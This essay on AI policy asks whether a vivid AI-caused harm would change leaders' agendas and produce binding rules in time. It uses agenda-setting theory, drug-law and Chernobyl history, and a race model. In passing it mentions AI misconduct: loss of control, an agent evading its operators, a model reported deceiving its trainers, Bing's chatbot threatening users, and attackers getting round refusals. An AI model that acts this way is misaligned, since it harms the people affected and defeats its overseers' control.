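# Would one vivid AI-caused harm change leaders' policy agendas, and would the response come in time?

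## How an event reaches a leader's agenda

Many people who work on artificial intelligence (AI) policy expect governments to act on the technology's gravest dangers only after it has done visible harm. Suppose an AI system causes a harm that everyone sees, and the next morning a head of government must decide what to do. She can make a statement, order an inquiry, send a bill to parliament, or wait for public attention to fade. The harm might change what she works on over the following months, but even then, anything she starts might take effect too late to prevent a worse harm.

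For decades before anyone asked about AI, political scientists studied whether a vivid harm changes leaders' agendas. They use "agenda" to mean the short list of problems that leaders are giving serious attention to at a given time. Maricopa Community Colleges' textbook chapter *Agendas and Agenda Setting* uses the word more loosely, for everything that the news media, interest groups and the public are currently discussing. The narrow sense is more useful here because a head of government can work on only a few things at once.

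### Three streams and a window

The best-known account of how a problem gets onto the agenda comes from the American political scientist John Kingdon, who interviewed people in health and transport policy for his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. Kingdon described three streams of activity that run through government at the same time, largely independently of one another. In the problem stream, people argue over which conditions deserve attention, drawing on statistics, evaluations of existing programmes and sudden events. In the policy stream, officials, academics and lobbyists work out proposals, often for years and with no particular crisis in mind. The politics stream consists of elections, the balance of parties, pressure from interest groups and politicians' sense of the public mood.

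When the three come together, a major policy change becomes possible for a short time, which Kingdon called a policy window. A policy entrepreneur is a person or group that promotes a ready proposal and waits for a policy window to get it adopted.

Suppose an AI agent (a program that carries out long tasks with little supervision) disables a large city's ambulance dispatch system for nine hours, and forty people die. A former health official has spent four years on a draft law that would require emergency services to test such agents before relying on them. He has shown it to two ministries and rewritten it each time they objected. An election is seven months away, and the small coalition party that used to oppose the draft has stopped speaking against it. The policy window is open because there is a problem, a ready proposal and less political opposition. The official, acting as the policy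 entrepreneur, telephones the head of government's office on the first morning. Without his draft, the same deaths might well lead to an inquiry instead, with a report that arrives while ministers are busy with a budget dispute.

In Kingdon's theory, a proposal has to be drafted before the window opens. Cairney (2018), in *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs*, quotes his explanation that once it opens, "it is too late to develop a new proposal from scratch". A workable proposal has to be circulated among the people who could block it and revised to meet their objections, which can take years or decades. Leaders' attention shifts much faster. The USA Patriot Act fits this pattern. Congress passed it soon after the attacks of 11 September 2001, while the commission that investigated the attacks started work more than a year after them. Birkland (2019), in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity,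 and Time*, notes that many of the Act's provisions, if not most, were already on the wish list of the American political right.

The theory has exceptions, and one may matter for AI. Cairney cites Hall's (1993) study of British politics, in which a crisis was deep enough to discredit the old ideas and their proponents, so the usual slow preparation mattered less. An unprecedented AI disaster could conceivably do the same. Policy windows also open without a disaster, and Howlett's (1998) study of Canada, as Cairney summarizes it, suggests that elections open them most often.

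How people describe a harm also matters. Signé's survey of this research, *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (2026), describes work by Schiff (2024) on social media and the United States Congress. Schiff found that public attention to AI influenced what members of Congress attended to when the discussion was about the economy, but not when it was about ethics. The official in the invented case might therefore do better to talk about the outage's economic cost. A policy entrepreneur doesn't have to want more regulation. Signé also reports an argument by Khanal and colleagues (2025) that the largest technology companies now work in all three streams at once, mainly for their own interests.

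### What counts as a focusing event

Kingdon observed that statistics alone often fail to get a problem noticed, and that it needs a push. He called this push a focusing event, which could be a crisis or disaster, a powerful symbol that catches on, or a policymaker's personal experience. His example of a symbol was the CAT scanner, which came to represent the rising cost of high-technology medicine.

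Thomas Birkland, a political scientist who studies disasters, thinks it is too broad to group disasters with symbols and policymakers' personal experiences. A disaster happens at a particular time and place, unlike the spread of a symbol. People in politics constantly make and promote symbols, with or without an event. A minister's experience of a parent's illness, for example, is a lasting motive for the minister, or one that a lobbyist can use. Birkland argues that symbols and personal experiences work quite differently from sudden disasters, so a researcher who counts all three together cannot learn much about any of them.

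Birkland's own definition dates from *After Disaster* (1997), a book on earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) reproduces the wording, which has five parts.

- The event is sudden. Specialists may have expected something of the kind eventually, but elected officials, general reporters and the public did not expect it then and there.
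- It is relatively rare. Birkland suspects that events which become frequent may stop working as focusing events.
- It does harm, or it reveals the possibility of future harm. Nobody has to have died.
- The harm falls, or could fall, on a definable area or community of interest. Kingdon had already noticed that one air crash draws more attention than many scattered car accidents, although flying is statistically safer than driving.
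- Policymakers and the public learn of it at virtually the same time, which leaves little room for anyone who would prefer to keep the matter quiet.

Birkland puts the word "potential" before the whole definition. An observer can check the five features on the day of the event, but can only tell later how much attention it draws and for how long. In his own work, Birkland looked for effects over the following two years.

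The ambulance case would meet all five conditions, but many AI harms would not. If an AI-run fraud takes a small sum from each of a hundred thousand people, the loss is as scattered as the harm from car accidents. If a company briefs ministers about a harm for a month before it tells the press, that harm does not meet the last condition.

Slow harms are harder to classify. DeLeo and colleagues argue that COVID-19 was not a focusing event in Birkland's sense, because it was not sudden, did not surprise experts and was not confined to one place, but the article *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing* treats the pandemic as a prime example of one. The disagreement is partly about how to define the term. DeLeo and colleagues found that the pandemic had a profound effect on the agendas of Congress and the American media, and they see no sharp line between an event and a set of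 statistics that worsens very quickly, as the case counts did in the Ebola epidemic of 2014. The distinction still matters for AI. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) says that loss of control, in which an AI system leaves its authorised limits and its operators can no longer stop it, would probably not happen overnight. If so, the AI harm that many specialists fear most could resemble a pandemic more than an air crash, and evidence from earthquakes and oil spills would be a weaker guide to it.

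### Four steps from attention to a rule in force

When a harm reaches the agenda, it has changed only what leaders are thinking about. Four steps lie between the event and any legal protection against the next one.

1. Attention: leaders take up the problem. Speeches, hearings and news coverage are the usual signs.
2. A formal proposal: someone puts a bill, a draft regulation or a draft order before the body that can adopt it.
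3. A binding rule: that body adopts the proposal and so creates a legal duty.
4. A rule in force: the date from which the duty applies has arrived, and some authority can enforce it.

The time from the harm to the fourth step is the response lag.

Researchers after Kingdon divide the process at similar points. Signé describes a model by Herweg and colleagues (2015) with two windows. The agenda window produces a proposal, and in the decision window politicians adopt it or drop it. Party numbers and veto powers matter mostly in the decision window. Øvald (2024) revised the model, arguing that the agenda window produces only commitments and that the proposal still has to be written. For example, a head of government who promises on television that this will never happen again has made a commitment but does not yet have a proposal.

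An event can fail at any of the later steps. After the 1999 shooting at Columbine High School, attention was intense, but Birkland and a colleague found that the press and Congress offered many explanations: easy access to guns, violent games and music, lax parents, and too little money for prevention. Each explanation implied a different remedy. DeLeo and colleagues add that on bitterly contested subjects, rival camps may flood the debate with their own accounts to crowd out the others. People who prefer the existing rules have an easier task, because they can object to acting in haste and wait for the mood to pass. Birkland once assumed that a focusing event makes the cause of a problem clearer. In the 2019 paper, he withdrew this and proposed that an event first increases the number of explanations and remedies, most of which then drop out over time.

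Columbine also shows how proposals can fail to become binding rules. The constitution made it hard for Congress to restrict the content of entertainment, and Congress does not run schools. It could not pass stricter gun control either, which Birkland attributed to the influence of the National Rifle Association, the main American gun lobby. Congress instead enacted harsher punishment for school shooters and more money for school security and violence prevention, which were hardly the measures that most of the argument had been about. This is a reason to be cautious about counting laws, since DeLeo and colleagues point out that many statutes passed after a disaster do little more than send extra money through existing programmes.

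The last step, carrying out the policy, can also fail, even without much open opposition. Most countries agreed to the same package of measures in the World Health Organization's tobacco convention, but Cairney reports that they have carried it out very unevenly, and in some places hardly at all. Even successful action can be slow. The United States had about as much political will as a government ever has after the September 2001 attacks, but the Department of Homeland Security, which it created in response, didn't open until 2003.

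Some events do get a proposal enacted. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in Alaska ended a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. Congress had already been considering legislation during the deadlock, so it did not have to start from nothing after the spill.

### Warning shots and near misses

People who write about AI risk more often speak of "warning shots", meaning events short of catastrophe that make a larger future danger credible to the public or to leaders. Usage is not settled. A contributor to the online discussion *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* insists that nothing bad happens in a true warning shot, because a shot that hits someone is simply a shooting. The same contributor objects, more seriously, that the definition is circular. If a warning shot is whatever event convinces people of a risk, then "a warning shot would convince people"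 is true by definition and cannot be used to predict anything. The contributor adds that an event one person considers a warning shot may look to another like a minor bug with an easy patch.

The complaint seems right, and Birkland's "potential" suggests a way to fix it, which is to describe the event by features that anyone can check beforehand and then study its effect. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* partly does this by listing criteria for an effective warning shot. The event has to be likely to occur, visceral enough for people to notice, sudden, and timely, meaning that it comes while an effective preventive response is still possible. Birkland's definition doesn't include timeliness. Governments can normally still regulate tankers after an oil spill, but the people most worried about AI think a warning could come too late for anything to be done.

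A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania nearly fits this definition. Part of the reactor's fuel melted, but there was no visible damage and by all accounts nobody died. Supporters of nuclear power told Congress that the accident was a success because the backup systems had worked. Near misses are weak political evidence because an event without victims can support a reassuring account as easily as an alarming one.

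These terms overlap because each describes a different aspect of an event. "Focusing event" describes how a harm, or the sign of one, arrives and how people learn of it. "Warning shot" describes what people come to believe about the future, and "near miss" describes only the outcome. The ambulance failure is a focusing event whatever anyone concludes from it. It becomes a warning shot if people see it as a sign of a danger larger than one badly managed contract. If an engineer had restored the system before the first emergency call, the failure would have been a near miss, and if the city had then kept quiet about it, no leader's agenda would have changed.

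### Three rival expectations

One view is that only a visible disaster will move governments, because the danger stays abstract until it has victims. Another is that a single harm would lead to little new law, because governments would miss it, absorb it or soon forget it. A third is that waiting for harm is too late and leaders can act sooner. The online essay *Warning shots* argues that concern has grown very fast since the start of 2026, and that job losses could create the political will without any catastrophe. The three views disagree about whether leaders need a harm before they pay attention, and whether their attention lasts until a rule binds anyone. They also disagree about whether a rule made after the harm could take effect before the point of no return, after which no policy could prevent the greater harm.

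## The view that only a visible disaster will move governments

The fullest written case for this view is *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper by Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) for the London think tank Chatham House. They thought that governments had failed to agree on binding international rules because such rules went against their interests. The United States hosts many of the largest AI companies and can regulate them at home, so it gains little from a treaty that constrains them. China cannot accept inspections that would give outsiders access to confidential training methods and model weights (the learned numbers that determine what a model does). Smaller powers worry about losing access to the technology. Better-designed summits would change none of this, and Wilkinson and colleagues concluded that rapid progress "may only become politically feasible when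 the costs of inaction become too great".

At least one person who runs an AI company apparently also expects national governments to wait for a disaster. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has repeated the executive's remark without naming him. Gardels's *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition* quotes Russell saying on a podcast that the executive doesn't expect governments to step in "until there's a Chernobyl-scale disaster", and that "he sees that as the best-case scenario". In the worse case, governments stay out and a much bigger, perhaps irreversible catastrophe comes later.

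This is second-hand evidence of one person's opinion. The executive presumably knows a good deal about how governments treat his industry, but he also has an interest in believing that nothing he does now would bring regulation sooner. Russell has expressed much the same view himself. The Indian broadcaster NDTV reported that he told its summit that only a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl would jolt world leaders into acting on AI safety. He may allow for exceptions. Gilman, who interviewed him for the podcast, writes in *Waiting for the AI Chernobyl* that Russell also described early talks between the White House and AI companies about a regime like that of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American agency that decides whether a new medicine may go on sale.

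Russell's examples of a large enough disaster, as Gilman reports them, were a cyberattack that shuts down a national power grid or freezes a country's financial system for weeks, and an engineered pathogen. He estimated that Chernobyl killed about four thousand people and cost a trillion dollars in today's money, and that COVID-19 killed twenty million and cost sixteen trillion dollars, which leaves a very wide range of sizes. *It's going to take a catastrophic event for AI safety to be taken seriously* (Cuthbertson, 2025) quotes a threshold that Mario Herger, a technology researcher in Silicon Valley, set in 2021. His "AI Pearl Harbor" would kill thousands of people or steal hundreds of billions of euros from a government. *AI Godfather Says to Get Ready for a Chernobyl-Style "Blackout"* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind current AI, thinks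 such a catastrophe is only a matter of time. He is forecasting the harm, and governments could still fail to respond to it, so well-known warnings like his don't support this view, though they are sometimes read that way.

### Why a harm might break the resistance

The argument depends on who pays for a safety rule and who benefits from it. Before any harm, the costs fall on firms that know what they stand to lose and can pay people to oppose the rule. The people it would save don't know who they are. In the invented ambulance case, the few companies that sell dispatch agents could have opposed the draft testing law at every meeting, while the forty people who later died would not have known to attend. After the deaths, reporters can interview forty families, and a minister who sides with the companies has to explain herself to those families. The companies may also decide that open opposition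 would hurt them more than the law would.

Wilkinson and colleagues expect something similar among states. Crisis conditions, they write, "compress decision timelines, weaken vetoes and elevate coordination as a solution". A veto here means any power to block a decision, constitutional or not. In the Chatham House paper's chapter on past crises, they add that authority concentrates in officials, regulators or technical experts, who can get round the people who would normally stop them. This lasts only until attention moves on, the affected interests regroup or another crisis begins.

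Scholars of regulation have long held a version of this view. In *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation*, a study of the American drug law of 1938, Carpenter and Sin (2007) call it a commonplace that new regulatory statutes follow crises, tragedies or scandals. In what they call the "tragedy narrative", a dramatic event provokes a public outcry that pushes elected officials to regulate. They take the name from the political scientist Lawrence Rothenberg, who treats the narrative as an alternative to capture theory, in which regulation ends up serving the industry it is supposed to control. The 1938 law is a standard example of the tragedy narrative, although its history is more complicated.

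### Elixir Sulfanilamide and the law of 1938

In 1933 the main American food and drug law dated from 1906, and companies did not have to test a new medicine for toxicity before selling it. Rexford Tugwell, the Assistant Secretary of Agriculture, got President Roosevelt's approval to revise the law. FDA officials and Department of Agriculture lawyers did most of the drafting, with three outside advisers. One of the advisers, the law professor David Cavers, later wrote a history of the bill, *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*. The drafters kept the FDA in its existing role of policing violations after they had happened. Cavers thought that a licensing system, if feasible, would greatly increase protection for consumers, but that Congress would never have accepted one.

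Senator Royal Copeland of New York introduced the bill in June 1933 and later admitted he had not read all of it. It took five years and one day to get through Congress. In Cavers's account, the costs were concentrated on the food, drug and cosmetics industries, which consisted largely of small and medium-sized firms spread across the country, so every member of the House had at least some affected interest in the district. Newspapers and magazines feared losing advertising revenue and mostly ignored the bill. The *New York Times* seems to have put it on the front page only once in five years, to report a disturbance in the Senate galleries. Roosevelt supported the bill but gave other legislation priority. According to *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine 1981), the parties had settled most of their arguments by 1937, but Congress had still not acted.

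That autumn the Massengill company sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, the first of the sulfa drugs used against bacterial infections. The company had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, which is poisonous. Seventy-one adults and thirty-four children died, according to The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*. The firm had broken the law only by calling the product an "elixir", a word that implied it contained alcohol. Nearly all of the FDA's 239 field inspectors and chemists searched for the remaining elixir, and they recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons. In mid-November, both houses of Congress passed resolutions that required the Secretary of Agriculture to account for the deaths, and his report appeared in a medical journal as *Elixir Sulfanilamide* (1938). Roosevelt signed the new Act on 25 June 1938.

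So a bill was ready, as was an agency with inspectors, thirty years of experience and a list of the old law's defects. The deaths sped up the bill's passage and led to one large new provision, which required companies to show that a new drug was safe before they sold it. *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act* recounts how this requirement began to turn the FDA from a policing agency into one that evaluated drugs in advance. In 1933, the drafters had settled for a much more limited policing role. The FDA's history, *Part II: 1938, Food, Drug, Cosmetic Act*, credits the public outcry with both the new drug provisions and the passage of the bill.

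Cavers gives two reasons to doubt that the deaths forced Congress to act by rousing the public. He wrote that throughout the five years there was "seldom reason to doubt that some new law would be passed", and that his side was fighting mainly to keep the bill's essential provisions. If he was right, the disaster produced an earlier and stronger law, but some law could have passed without it. He also insisted that the bill never attracted widespread public attention, and he suspected that only a small fraction of the public knew it had passed. The deaths may have mainly influenced members of Congress and the drug trade, who were already following the bill, and public alarm may have mattered less than accounts of the tragedy suggest.

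### Thalidomide and the amendments of 1962

The next major change to American drug law began as a campaign about prices. Senator Estes Kefauver of Tennessee opened hearings on the drug industry in 1959, and his 1961 bill would have made companies license their patents to competitors after a few years and prove that their drugs worked. The 1938 Act required proof only of safety. The industry fought the bill, and by early summer 1962 other senators had removed much of what Kefauver wanted.

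Thalidomide, a sedative that many pregnant women took, had meanwhile caused thousands of severe birth defects, mostly in Europe. It never went on general sale in the United States, because Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the FDA, kept asking the American company that wanted to sell it for better evidence of safety. Doctors had given out trial samples, so some American children were harmed, but far fewer than in West Germany. In July 1962 the *Washington Post* told Kelsey's story on its front page. Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments that October.

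As in 1937, a bill and an agency to administer it, the FDA, already existed. The new scandal restored some of the bill's strength and changed which parts survived. Lawmakers kept the requirement that companies prove a drug's effectiveness, and they strengthened the FDA's control over approvals and over trials on patients. They left out the patent provisions, which had been the centre of Kefauver's attack on drug prices.

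The remedy did not match the harm very closely. Thalidomide worked as a sedative but was unsafe, and the 1938 Act, which Kelsey had used to question the drug, already covered safety. The best-known requirement of the 1962 law, that drugs be proven effective, came from a senator's existing draft on a related subject, as one would expect from Kingdon's theory. The case also suggests that a country can learn from victims elsewhere. Thalidomide was largely a near miss for the United States, but photographs of affected children in Europe made it hard to argue that the episode proved the existing system was good enough.

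### Chernobyl and the conventions of 1986

Reactor 4 at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in Soviet Ukraine exploded on 26 April 1986. Two days later, workers at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden detected unusually high radiation. The Soviet government had said nothing publicly, and it admitted the accident only after Swedish officials pressed it. By then, radioactive material had spread across much of Europe. Soviet specialists gave a full account in late August at a meeting of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the body through which states cooperate on nuclear energy.

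In September, five months after the explosion, the IAEA's member states adopted two binding conventions. One requires a government to tell other countries promptly about a nuclear accident that could send radiation across its borders. The other sets out how countries can request and provide help. According to Wilkinson and colleagues, Cold War tensions had blocked binding agreements of this kind.

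The negotiators had much to build on. In 1984 and 1985 the IAEA had issued voluntary guidelines on emergency assistance and on reporting accidents, and the conventions turned much of that material into legal duties. The Soviet Union was already a member of the IAEA, so it didn't have to be persuaded to join a new organisation, and Western governments could negotiate there without appearing to accept a Soviet forum. The agency employed nuclear engineers and lawyers who could draft a treaty. The accident also exposed an obvious gap in the law, because the Soviet government had not warned its neighbours and no convention yet required it to.

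The two conventions, however, cover what governments do after an accident and do not require anyone to build or run reactors more safely. States did not adopt a binding treaty on the safety of nuclear power plants until 1994, eight years after the explosion. An AI disaster with the same political effect might therefore lead quickly to an international duty to report serious incidents, but much more slowly, if at all, to limits on the systems that cause them.

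### The conditions

In their Chatham House paper, Wilkinson and colleagues list four characteristics that make a disaster more likely to lead to lasting international rules. They do not claim that every large disaster would be enough.

- People can frame the problem clearly and nobody can plausibly deny it, as with an infrastructure failure, economic harm or loss of life.
- The harm affects all the major powers about equally, so that none of them can shift the blame or claim a strategic advantage.
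- It happens in a sector where technical experts already have authority, such as finance, cybersecurity or critical infrastructure.
- Institutions or procedures for coordination already exist in that field.

They base the list mainly on three crises: the financial crisis of 2007–08, which they count as a success, the WannaCry attack of 2017 and the COVID-19 pandemic. WannaCry was ransomware, a program that locks a computer's files and demands payment. It infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day, and it cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. Britain's recently created National Cyber Security Centre coordinated the response and gained authority from it, and the government then reorganised how it handles such attacks. Very little followed internationally, because no institution had jurisdiction over the problem.

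Wilkinson and colleagues use COVID-19 as their example of failure. By their criteria, the pandemic was large enough but met almost none of the other conditions. By official counts it killed more than seven million people, and estimates of total excess deaths run from 19.2 million to 36.3 million. The World Health Organization could not enforce anything, governments argued over where the virus came from, and many put their own vaccine supply first. Countries eventually adopted a pandemic agreement, but Wilkinson and colleagues complain that critical parts of its guidance are missing or not binding.

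Wilkinson and colleagues use Chernobyl prominently, but it fits the list poorly. The fallout hit the Soviet Union and its European neighbours much harder than the United States or Japan, and everyone knew the reactor was Soviet. Wilkinson and colleagues say that crises in which countries can blame a specific actor are among the least likely to produce agreement, yet two conventions followed Chernobyl within months. Perhaps having a clear culprit does little harm to negotiations when the culprit is willing to take part. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, had begun to favour more openness, and a duty to report future accidents placed little burden on his government.

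Two further conditions seem to matter at least as much. In the drug cases and at Chernobyl, investigators could trace the harm to a solvent, a pill or a reactor, and someone had already worked out all or most of a remedy. An AI harm might meet neither condition. After a failure in a payment system, for example, the company that built the model could blame the bank that deployed it, and the bank could blame an outside attacker. Governments also had no AI equivalent of the IAEA in March 2026, when Wilkinson and colleagues found no international body that looked well suited to handling a global AI crisis. The ambulance failure would come closer to meeting some of these conditions, but because its victims all lived in one city, it would be more likely to lead to a national testing law than a treaty.

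The historian Timothy Garton Ash (2026) considers even the Chatham House forecast too hopeful. In *Are we heading for an AI Hiroshima?*, he puts the chance of some AI disaster above 90 per cent, but fears that even one comparable to Hiroshima would not unite countries enough to control the technology.

### Famous cases and forgotten ones

People remember Elixir Sulfanilamide, thalidomide and Chernobyl partly because laws followed them. Anyone who starts from famous laws and looks back for their causes will find many disasters but miss those after which governments did nothing. The 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan received the same top severity rating as Chernobyl, and the IAEA, which was available both times, had twenty-five more years of experience. Its members still agreed only on a non-binding action plan. The three famous successes therefore cannot show how often disasters lead to law.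 Answering that requires studies that also count the failures.

Wilkinson and colleagues have an answer to this. They write that not every crisis changes how governments regulate, and they say they chose their three main cases for differences in scale and type of response. One of the three is a failure, and they add climate change as a second failure. They claim that a crisis creates an opening, which governments can use well, badly or not at all. This reply is fair but limited, because their four conditions still come mostly from three cases. Many other lists of conditions would fit so few cases equally well, and Chernobyl is already hard to fit to theirs.

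The objection is stronger against the claim that a disaster *will* move governments than against the claim that *only* a disaster will. Choosing cases where a disaster did move governments proves very little about the first claim. For the second, it makes sense to start with laws and check what came before each of them, provided that they are not all famous laws with a tragedy attached. In *The 1938 Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act*, the FDA remarks that this was neither the first nor the last public health bill to reach a president only after a disaster. However, Carpenter and Sin's examples of the tragedy narrative include Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle*, which eased the passage of the 1906 food and drug law, and the Nader report on car safety. Both publications were about continuing harms rather than sudden disasters.

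Governments also signed the Antarctic Treaty in 1959 and the Outer Space Treaty in 1967 without waiting for a catastrophe in either place. A defender of the disaster view can reply that neither treaty restrained a large, already profitable industry. Wilkinson and colleagues also say only that international regimes have "rarely" emerged from foresight alone. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which restricted the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is harder to explain this way. Chemical companies had resisted regulation for about a decade. Scientists reported the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, before anyone could identify a victim, and DuPont, a leading producer, came to support controls once it had substitutes to sell.

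## The view that one harm would be missed, absorbed or forgotten

The drug laws and the nuclear conventions followed harms that people noticed at the time and could soon trace to a cause. Anton Leicht, in *Against Wake-Up Calls*, doubts that early AI harms will be both noticed and traced this quickly. He is writing for people who propose AI rules that no legislature would pass today and say a "wake-up call" will change that. He thinks the event they are waiting for may never come, or may come without anyone connecting it to AI.

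### Harms that draw little notice

Leicht begins by arguing that past AI models caused little serious harm mainly because they weren't much help to anyone who wanted to cause it. As models become more capable, safety depends on them refusing dangerous requests and on developers blocking attempts to get round the refusals. These safeguards work best against casual offenders. An amateur who might have caused a small, alarming harm gives up, while a determined group finds a loophole or runs a stolen copy of the model with the safeguards removed. A group that goes to that much trouble probably wants to do something large. The first serious misuse the public hears about could therefore be very large, with no smaller cases before it to learn from.

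Leicht acknowledges that this might change if openly released models, which anyone can modify, catch up with the best ones. The argument also covers only deliberate misuse. In the invented case, nobody attacked the ambulance dispatch agent, so a model trained to refuse criminals could have failed in the same way.

He expects near misses to have almost no political effect. A developer's tests might catch an unreliable model before release, or a laboratory supplier might cancel an AI agent's suspicious order for a pathogen. Specialists would put such cases in their presentations, but few would make national news. This matters most if AI harms become more likely without becoming visibly larger, because a growing number of near misses would then be the main warning, and hardly anyone outside the field would see it.

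Job losses could be too gradual to cause alarm. Leicht imagines consulting and software firms hiring slightly fewer graduates each year, online piecework declining a little, and new companies needing fewer employees. No single month would be bad enough to make headlines. The people who lose work may eventually be numerous enough to have political power, but by then the displacement that earlier policy could have prevented or softened will already have happened.

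### Establishing that AI was involved

Attribution would be fairly easy in the ambulance case because the city bought the agent from a known company, whose engineers could probably recover a record of what the agent did. Investigators of a cyberattack have no purchase contract to start from. Leicht points out that the victims first see frozen screens and ransom demands, and only later ask how the attackers got in. Fraudulent emails written by an AI model can look like the work of a skilled human. If investigators find that the attackers used AI, they still have to judge whether the attack would have failed without it. In the meantime, a government may order hospitals and power companies to improve their security, which could be sensible but does nothing about the model that helped the attackers.

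The WannaCry attack of 2017 didn't involve AI, but it shows how a government can respond before it knows who was responsible. More than a third of the trusts that run England's public hospitals found encrypted files on their devices. Some other trusts shut down their systems because they hadn't received central advice early enough. Ministers told the public that the attack was global and untargeted. By evening, an independent researcher had stopped the spread by buying a domain name. Governments didn't formally blame a group linked to North Korea until later.

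Britain could reform without waiting for that finding, because the attackers had used a known software flaw and the weaknesses were in its own computers and procedures. When it reorganised after the attack, it gave cyber risks a place in the government's main emergency unit. Abroad, as Chatham House recounts, widespread criticism helped to establish a clearer norm that hospitals should be off limits, though not a new law. Late attribution therefore doesn't rule out reform, but it may influence what gets reformed. After an AI-enabled attack, hospitals could end up with better defences while AI developers' duties stayed the same.

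Epidemics are even harder to trace, since a pathogen can spread worldwide long before anyone knows where it came from. Leicht gives the example of COVID-19, saying that serious discussion of a possible laboratory leak began only years after the virus had killed millions. That somewhat exaggerates the delay, because President Biden ordered an intelligence review of the virus's origin in May 2021, about a year and a half after the first known cases. The review didn't settle the question, and people still dispute the answer. If someone used AI to help engineer a virus, investigators would have to establish the virus's origin before they could examine the AI's role. Leicht wants policy organisations to invest in identifying AI's part in a harm much faster, because he expects the policy window to open when the harm happens, whether or not anyone has found the cause.

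### Understanding what the harm means

Even if a harm is quickly and correctly attributed to AI, people may not treat it as a warning. Holly Elmore argues in *Regulation cannot be written in blood alone* that people take a disaster as a warning only if they already have some idea of what it would mean. Elmore founded PauseAI US, which campaigns to pause development of the most capable AI systems. She imagines an AI system that controls machines in intensive care units and kills several thousand patients because it calculates that their deaths would minimise cost and suffering. The news comes out one hospital at a time. One hospital blames a power cut and another a faulty software update, while a bereaved family suspects murder. By the time investigators find the real cause, much of the public has moved on, and some of those still paying attention start a debate about end-of-life care.

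Elmore argues that for a warning shot to be effective, people must already know that the information it gives would confirm the danger, recognise it quickly, and see what to do next. She thinks even specialists have failed at this. She says everyone in AI safety once agreed that a model caught deceiving its trainers would be a reason to stop development. When researchers at the AI company Anthropic reported behaviour of that kind, experts argued over whether it counted. She probably overstates the earlier agreement, but a group that hasn't decided in advance what would alarm it can easily respond to a warning by arguing about definitions.

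In her hospital story, confusion is very likely because the system kills in different ways in different places. In 1962, people with no theory of drug regulation could understand photographs of children injured by thalidomide once they knew that the mothers had taken a particular pill. Elmore's argument seems strongest for an event that does little damage but is evidence of a much larger danger, such as an AI agent that evades its operators for a day and only runs up a bill.

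Failures by weak systems are especially easy to dismiss. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which sometimes called itself Sydney, threatened some of its users but had no means of hurting them. A comment under Elmore's essay quotes the pseudonymous writer Gwern, who compared laughing at the chatbot to laughing at small children who behave like sociopaths. Adults can laugh at the children because almost all of them grow up to be normal, moral people. Nobody has similar grounds for assuming that a more capable chatbot will turn out well, so a failed attempt that looks harmless may be good evidence of what a stronger system would do.

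A shock could also leave matters worse than before. Leaders might become more afraid without learning which systems are dangerous or which rules would help. Frightened officials could write a bad rule that is hard to remove. Countries with the most careful developers might restrict them first, which would help less careful ones elsewhere. Or a government might decide that it must have a technology capable of so much damage, and spend more on it. These are guesses about how people would behave. The drug laws of 1938 and 1962 give some reason to doubt them, because Congress passed those laws under pressure but worked from existing drafts. A panicked response is more likely for AI problems that have no worked-out remedy.

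### A race in which the size of the disaster cancels out

Suppose that leaders do understand the warning and are badly frightened. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that they would still race ahead, because each would fear losing to a rival more than it valued waiting. Tan, a finance scholar, models a race between two players, such as the United States and China, to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every kind of human intellectual work. He calls the player that deploys first the leader and the other the follower. Their payoffs depend on five quantities:

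- V is the value of an AGI that works safely.
- S is the share of that value that goes to the follower. If the winner takes everything, S is zero.
- p is the probability that the AGI is safe. (Tan writes this as π.)
- D is the cost of a catastrophe to each player if it is not safe.
- I is what the leader spends to deploy it.

The expected payoffs are:

Leader: (1 − S)pV − (1 − p)D − I

Follower: SpV − (1 − p)D

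The follower suffers the full harm of a catastrophe although it deployed nothing, so the term (1 − p)D appears in both players' payoffs. Subtracting the follower's payoff from the leader's cancels this term and leaves (1 − 2S)pV − I. The size of D therefore does not affect a player's choice between leading and following.

For example, let V be 100, p be 0.8, I be 10 and S be zero. Suppose that both players at first estimate the loss from a catastrophe at 200, and that a smaller disaster then leads them to raise that estimate to 1,000.

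| Cost of catastrophe to each player | Payoff from leading | Payoff from following | Advantage of leading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 30 | −40 | 70 |
| 1,000 | −130 | −200 | 70 |

After the warning, the leader expects to lose 130 by deploying, but it deploys anyway because it expects to lose 200 if its rival goes first. Tan calls the range of values where this happens the "suicide region", and it grows as D grows. The result is worse still if each player thinks its own system is safer than its rival's, because the player who fears disaster most then has the strongest reason to hurry. If each believes that the rival's AGI has only a 0.7 chance of being safe, the advantage of leading rises from 90 before the warning to 170 after it.

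The algebra is right, but it covers only two outcomes, leading and following. If neither player deploys, there is no prize or catastrophe, and each gets roughly zero. With D at 200, a player would break such a truce to gain 30. With D at 1,000, it would expect to lose 130 by breaking the truce, so it would wait if it trusted the other to wait. In this example, a truce holds once D exceeds 350. Tan reports that Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), at the research organisation RAND, found something similar: mutual restraint becomes stable when the harm from a catastrophe exceeds the advantage of going first. He replies that they modelled the time before a race, whereas in his model the race has started and each player assumes the other will go ahead. Much of the disagreement is about whether a warning could change that belief, which his equations can't determine.

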